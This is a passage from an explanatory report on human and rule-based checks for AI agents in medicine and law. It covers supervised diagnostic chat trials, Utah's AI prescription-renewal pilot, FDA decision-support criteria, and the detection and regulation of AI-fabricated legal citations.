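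No physician had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%, and the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. The watching physician also corrected AMIE's errors with the patient afterwards. Live supervision is sensible for a first trial, but it takes a physician's full attention for every conversation, so it can't relieve a shortage of physicians, though the delayed review in guardrailed AMIE might.

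### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah gives an agent more freedom, but on a much narrower task. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has been able to renew prescriptions that a clinician originally wrote. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah was the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor.

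The programme launched with about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. A physician must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can renew that class by itself. After that, the system is supposed to send uncertain cases to a physician, so it depends on the confidence signals that often fail in agents.

A rule gate can enforce the drug list exactly and check the pharmacy's record for an earlier prescription. It is harder to check whether the drug is still right for the patient. For example, lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, can harm a fetus, so a patient who has become pregnant since the last prescription needs a different drug. The system can't learn about the pregnancy from the old prescription. It has to ask, and the patient has to know the answer and give it truthfully.

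The 250 reviews are a reasonable start, but they can't rule out rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The state could keep sending physicians a random sample of renewals after the first 250, which would also reveal whether the system gets worse after an update.

Before the launch, Doctronic compared its own system with doctors on 500 urgent care cases and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. This doesn't answer the question, because urgent care patients arrive with a new complaint, whereas the risk in a renewal is that something has changed since the last visit. The system and the doctor could also agree on a plan that is wrong.

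Constantin reported in July that the state's medical board wanted the programme halted. In October, Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, described the programme's purpose as easing a severe shortage of clinicians. Both concerns are legitimate, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills while waiting for an appointment is also at risk. Comparing the two risks would require data from the live programme on how many renewals physicians would have refused, how many the system wrongly refused and how many patients came to harm, as well as data on how often patients elsewhere go without their drugs.

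### Do medical models abstain when they should?

Sending uncertain cases to a physician works only if the model recognises them. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability by replacing the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers". A model that understood the question should have chosen the new option. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models often picked a wrong treatment or diagnosis because it was on the list.

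These models are now old, and choosing "none of the other answers" is not quite the same as declining to answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention directly on medical multiple-choice questions. Even accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Giving a model an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt.

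Guardrailed AMIE's interviews also tested abstention, although AMIE had to withhold advice whether or not it was certain. Its 90% compliance rate is encouraging because patients were pressing for answers. In one interview, the patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, and AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. A blanket ban like this is easier to follow than an instruction to abstain only when uncertain, because the model doesn't have to assess its own uncertainty.

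Similar evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) gave IBM's CUGA agent a list of questions that its tools could not answer. The agent had previously failed every run of five recruitment tasks by asking for irrelevant details or calling the wrong tools. With the list, it correctly declined to answer every time.

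### A demonstration from IBM

CUGA also has a healthcare workflow, which IBM demonstrated in May 2026. An insured user asks for primary care doctors nearby. The agent has stored instructions to look up the user's insurance, convert "primary care" to the insurer's internal code, search every page of results and keep only doctors in the insurer's network. The agent then returns a table of doctors.

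On 27 insurance tasks, the full policy system raised success from 75% to 100% with one open model and from 81% to 96% with Claude Opus 4.5. These tasks test how well an agent follows a procedure, not whether patients benefit. The instructions in the healthcare workflow are also in the agent's prompt, so they guide the agent but don't enforce anything.

CUGA has gates that can block a request or pause a tool call until a person approves it. IBM demonstrated them on attempts to delete customer contacts and a database. A hospital would need to test them on medical actions, such as changing a dose.

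### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts certain software that helps clinicians make decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
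2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical references.
3. It supports a clinician's decision and doesn't drive it.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first criterion, and an outline from the CITI Program, a training provider, covers the next two. The fourth, which is the most relevant to gates, requires that the maker not intend clinicians to "rely primarily" on the software's recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

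The exemption doesn't cover software that diagnoses or treats without a clinician. Such software can't meet the last two criteria, because there is no clinician to support and nobody to review its reasons. The FDA states that its device policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

An agent that renews prescriptions by itself seems to fall on the regulated side of that line. However, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its own requirements for the programme, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. For now, the limits on Doctronic's system come mainly from the company's arrangement with the state.

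A tool like Penda's, used in a US clinic, would have a better claim to the exemption because it gives a reason with each alert and leaves the decision to the clinician. But the fourth criterion concerns what the software is designed to let clinicians do, so a tool could meet it even if automation bias led clinicians to accept every recommendation unread, or if they dismissed every alert. A clinic can check for either problem by running the tool silently for some clinicians, as Penda did, and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who see the alerts.

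## What have gates achieved in law?

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief, or written legal argument, that cited earlier court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Fake citations have been the best-known failure of AI in legal work ever since. They should be among the easiest errors to stop, because courts keep records of their decisions and a lawyer has to sign the brief, but other citation errors are much harder to catch.

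### Three tests for a citation

Suppose a law firm's agent drafts a brief arguing that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cites *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, 7 F.3d 357, 371 (3d Cir. 1993). According to the citation, the decision begins on page 357 of volume 7 of the Federal Reporter's third series, and the quoted words are on page 371. But page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. Verma (2026) created this error in *Is this Citation on Point?* by changing the page number from 364 to 371.

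| Test | What the check needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence: is there such a case? | A database of decisions | Pass |
| Quotation: do the quoted words appear there? | The text of the cited page | Fail |
| Support: does the source back up the point? | A reader who understands both | Fail |

A rule gate can test existence by looking up the volume and page and comparing the case's name. The name matters because a model may attach an invented name to a real number. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of 995 F.2d 348, which a model cited as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

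A rule gate can also check a quotation by searching for its exact words, but the search needs a few conventions. *Who Checks the Citations?* instructs its checker to test only words inside quotation marks, accept an ellipsis in place of omitted words, and skip any word whose first letter is in brackets.

Deciding whether a citation supports a claim takes judgment, because lawyers often argue by analogy and two passages about the same doctrine can back different claims. The need for judgment also makes "reasonable" hard to encode. When Verma asked three legal analysts whether citations supported their points, all three agreed on nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs.

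In a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A gate that checked only quotations would have passed the corrected brief, even though it was no more accurate than the original.

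Some errors can pass all three tests. A higher court may since have overturned a real case that supports the point. To catch this, Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. Hicks also describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these mistakes.

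### Counting fake citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced false material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
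| --- | --- |
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, so far | 117 |

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The 19% fall from the first quarter to the third may be real, but recent counts in a database like this tend to rise as older decisions are found. Vaquill AI (2026) recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October. The database therefore grew by 150 cases in about six weeks, more than the 117 it listed for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older cases.

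The count also can't give an error rate. A case enters the database only if someone files a false citation, somebody notices, the court writes a decision about it and Charlotin finds that decision. In a hypothetical example, the database would gain 1,000 cases whether courts caught 10% of 10,000 bad filings or 50% of 2,000. If more lawyers start looking up their opponents' citations, the count could rise even if the number of fake citations falls.

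The geographic distribution of the cases is just as hard to interpret. About 68% of those listed in October were from the United States, but Charlotin says his coverage is strongest there because court information is easier to get. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate UK tracker had reached only 100 cases by late October, including suspected ones.

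Even the cause of a fake citation can be uncertain. On 4 December, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief but did not determine where they came from. The brief's author denied using AI to write the section that cited them. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the case as an AI incident. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and describes this as a judgment call.

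Measuring an error rate requires a sample that includes filings nobody complained about. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that used millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT, and the share of invalid citations did not spike after its release. The researchers warn that it is very hard to tell hallucinations from human mistakes at this scale.

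So the study doesn't show that fake citations are rare. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT write legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked whether the more than 8,000 citations existed and had matching names. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, but the rate rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. If lawyers had filed GPT-5.1's drafts unchecked, the share of bad citations might have stayed close to the usual 6%. The harm would have been greater, though, because a reader can often find the right case despite a typo, but can't find a case that was invented.

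### When a firm's own checks fail

Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, had an AI policy and a separate process for reviewing citations. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. According to Legal Cheek, the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist, so it failed all three tests. Opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

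Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in a letter of 18 April for AI hallucinations in a court filing (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). The firm wrote that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that its citation review had also missed the false citations (quoted in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). It later filed a corrected version (Insurance Journal, 2026).

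The policy required lawyers to verify anything an AI tool produced but, like a rule in an agent's prompt, it could not block the filing. Under a stricter design, the firm's filing software would hold every brief until a lookup had found each citation and a named person had confirmed reading the cited page. This gate would have stopped the citation to the nonexistent case, but it would have stopped the misdescribed authorities only if that person had read the pages carefully.

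Deadlines make careful reading less likely. In a Delaware case, a judge found AI-generated authorities in a brief that the local lawyer said had arrived at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local lawyer took responsibility anyway, and the judge fined only the two other lawyers. A firm could set its own deadline for the final draft a day before the court's, to leave time to fix citations that fail a lookup.

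Cases like these show that a checking policy can fail, but not how often, because firms have no reason to announce the fake citations their checks catch. Garner notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check citations, and that firms have little incentive to publicise a change in habits.

### Tests of research tools and automatic checkers

Legal publishers tried to prevent hallucinations by having their tools search a legal database before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In the best-known test of these tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, figures that UNC Law Library's *Handling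 Hallucinations* (2026) still cites. The team ran its tests in 2024, so the rates are a baseline and don't describe today's products.

Liu and colleagues tested whether an agent could catch false citations in text that was already written. They took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 model-written descriptions of cases, most of them wrong. The agent could search the web and the free database CourtListener, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. It caught 82.8% of the errors with GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, while GPT-5 without the agent's tools caught 63.1%.

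| Error | Share the GPT-5 agent caught |
| --- | --- |
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The name and number belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| The quotation has a word or two changed | 82.6% |
| The brief misdescribes the case | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The results in the first two rows come from Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the same study. The perfect score on nonexistent cases may slightly overstate performance, since the team created them by changing the volume, reporter or page to implausible values. Misquotes are a clearer weakness, and a checker should leave them to ordinary code, because a plain text search would catch every changed word if it had the right text.

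Only 47.6% of the agent's flags were correct. The share would be lower in real briefs, where errors are probably rarer than in this test. Some false flags came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 129 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. GPT-5 confirmed another 24 from other sources and left 60 undecided.

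A gate should leave a citation undecided when the evidence is missing. If it can return only "real" or "fake", every gap in its database will cause an error, so it also needs a "not found" result that lets it send the citation to someone with better access. That result is a more reliable reason to escalate than a model's confidence score because it depends on whether a search succeeded.

Access to case law is a serious problem in the United States. Many decisions that courts didn't formally publish are available mainly on paid services, and Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that a reader without a subscription may be unable to tell whether such a case is real. Free databases also lack the official page numbers, which is why the agent caught so few wrong page numbers. In Canada, a free public database covers all courts, and one Canadian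 tribunal remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search".

Long briefs may also take many steps to check. The agent took an average of 16.9 steps on excerpts that contained about 3.5 citations each, and it ran out of steps on 36.7% of them. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, and checking it at that rate would take roughly 5,000 steps. Much of the agent's work was wasted, because it repeated failed lookups in nearly a third of excerpts. A program that looked up every citation once before the agent started would avoid the repeated lookups.

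### Can a model judge whether a case supports the point?

Verma removed the access problem by giving each model the text of the cited page along with the paragraph from the brief or opinion. The model had to decide whether the page supported the claim. When Verma replaced the citation with an unrelated case, the 14 model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

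A stricter prompt told the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. These are the results for briefs:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Correct citations flagged, stricter prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% | 77.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% | 89.2% | 19.0% |
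| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% | 89.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 50.8% | 89.0% | 59.4% |

GPT-4o caught about as many wrong pages as much newer models, but only by flagging more than half of the correct citations.

Suppose a brief has 50 citations and one of them points to the wrong page. With the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 77% chance of catching it and would wrongly flag about 3.5 of the other 49. A lawyer can read four or five pages, so the model is useful as a second check. It can't replace reading the other pages, because it would miss the error almost a quarter of the time.

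The models' explanations could mislead a lawyer who relies on them. In the casino example, GPT-5 accepted page 371 and cited a sentence about context that isn't on the page. Roughly two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with a similar claim that the page "expressly states" the point. The checker should therefore show the lawyer the page, with the model's explanation below it or hidden.

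Exact search would have caught many of the errors that GPT-5 missed. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. It makes sense to run the lookup and then the quotation search before asking a model about support.

These results probably slightly understate the models' abilities. When the legal analysts reviewed a sample, they agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some citations with planted errors may still have supported the point. The models are also older than the best ones of late 2026. But a wrong page number is often harmless, and Verma's early experiments suggest that subtler errors, such as swapping two closely connected cases, may be even harder to detect.

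### The lawyer's signature

The oldest gate in this process is the lawyer who signs the brief. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind the argument. The rule applies no matter how the lawyer produced the text. In 2025 a federal court in Colorado sanctioned two lawyers for a brief with nearly thirty defective citations, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Attorneys for Submitting Brief with AI-Generated False Citations* (2025).

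The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. It allows the amount of checking to depend on the tool and the task, but the lawyer remains responsible for what goes to the court. Judges have been more specific about citations. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ordered a lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT to pay $1,000. The court described the duty as confirming that cited cases "exist and stand for the propositions" in the brief, as quoted in Denver Gazette (2026).

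Several courts have added rules in 2026. On 28 May, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (Mills, 2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require filers to independently verify any AI-generated citations and evidence, and can end a case over a violation.

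The Tenth Circuit has gone furthest among the federal appeals courts. From January 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation in a filing prepared with AI. Possible penalties include striking the document, treating the affected argument as waived and dismissing the appeal (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers argued that existing rules were enough, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

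Courts also differ on who may check AI-generated filings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* accepts a review by the filer "or another human". Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) describes a stricter standard. A paralegal can look up a case, but deciding whether it supports a legal argument is closer to a lawyer's work.

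All these certifications share a weakness as gates, because the court accepts the brief whether or not the certificate is true, and penalties come later, if someone notices. A signature also doesn't show what the lawyer did, and lawyers who sign many certificates may develop the approval fatigue seen in other reviewers. A certificate would be easier to audit if the firm recorded who read each cited page and when.

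The opposing side often does the checking, as it did for Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. Some courts now seem to expect this. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court refused to award the opposing lawyers a share of the sanctions because they hadn't reported the fabricated citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York hearing at which the judges asked a lawyer for the city why she hadn't flagged the other side's fabrications. She said she had read the brief but focused only on the part that concerned the city.

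People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose, and many can't afford the databases they would need to check a citation. Courts could help by running a free lookup on every brief at filing, but they shouldn't reject briefs automatically. If 6% of ordinary citations are defective and the errors are independent, a brief with 50 citations has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A strict gate would reject nearly every long brief, so the court should instead send the filer a list of the citations the lookup couldn't find and allow a few days to correct them.
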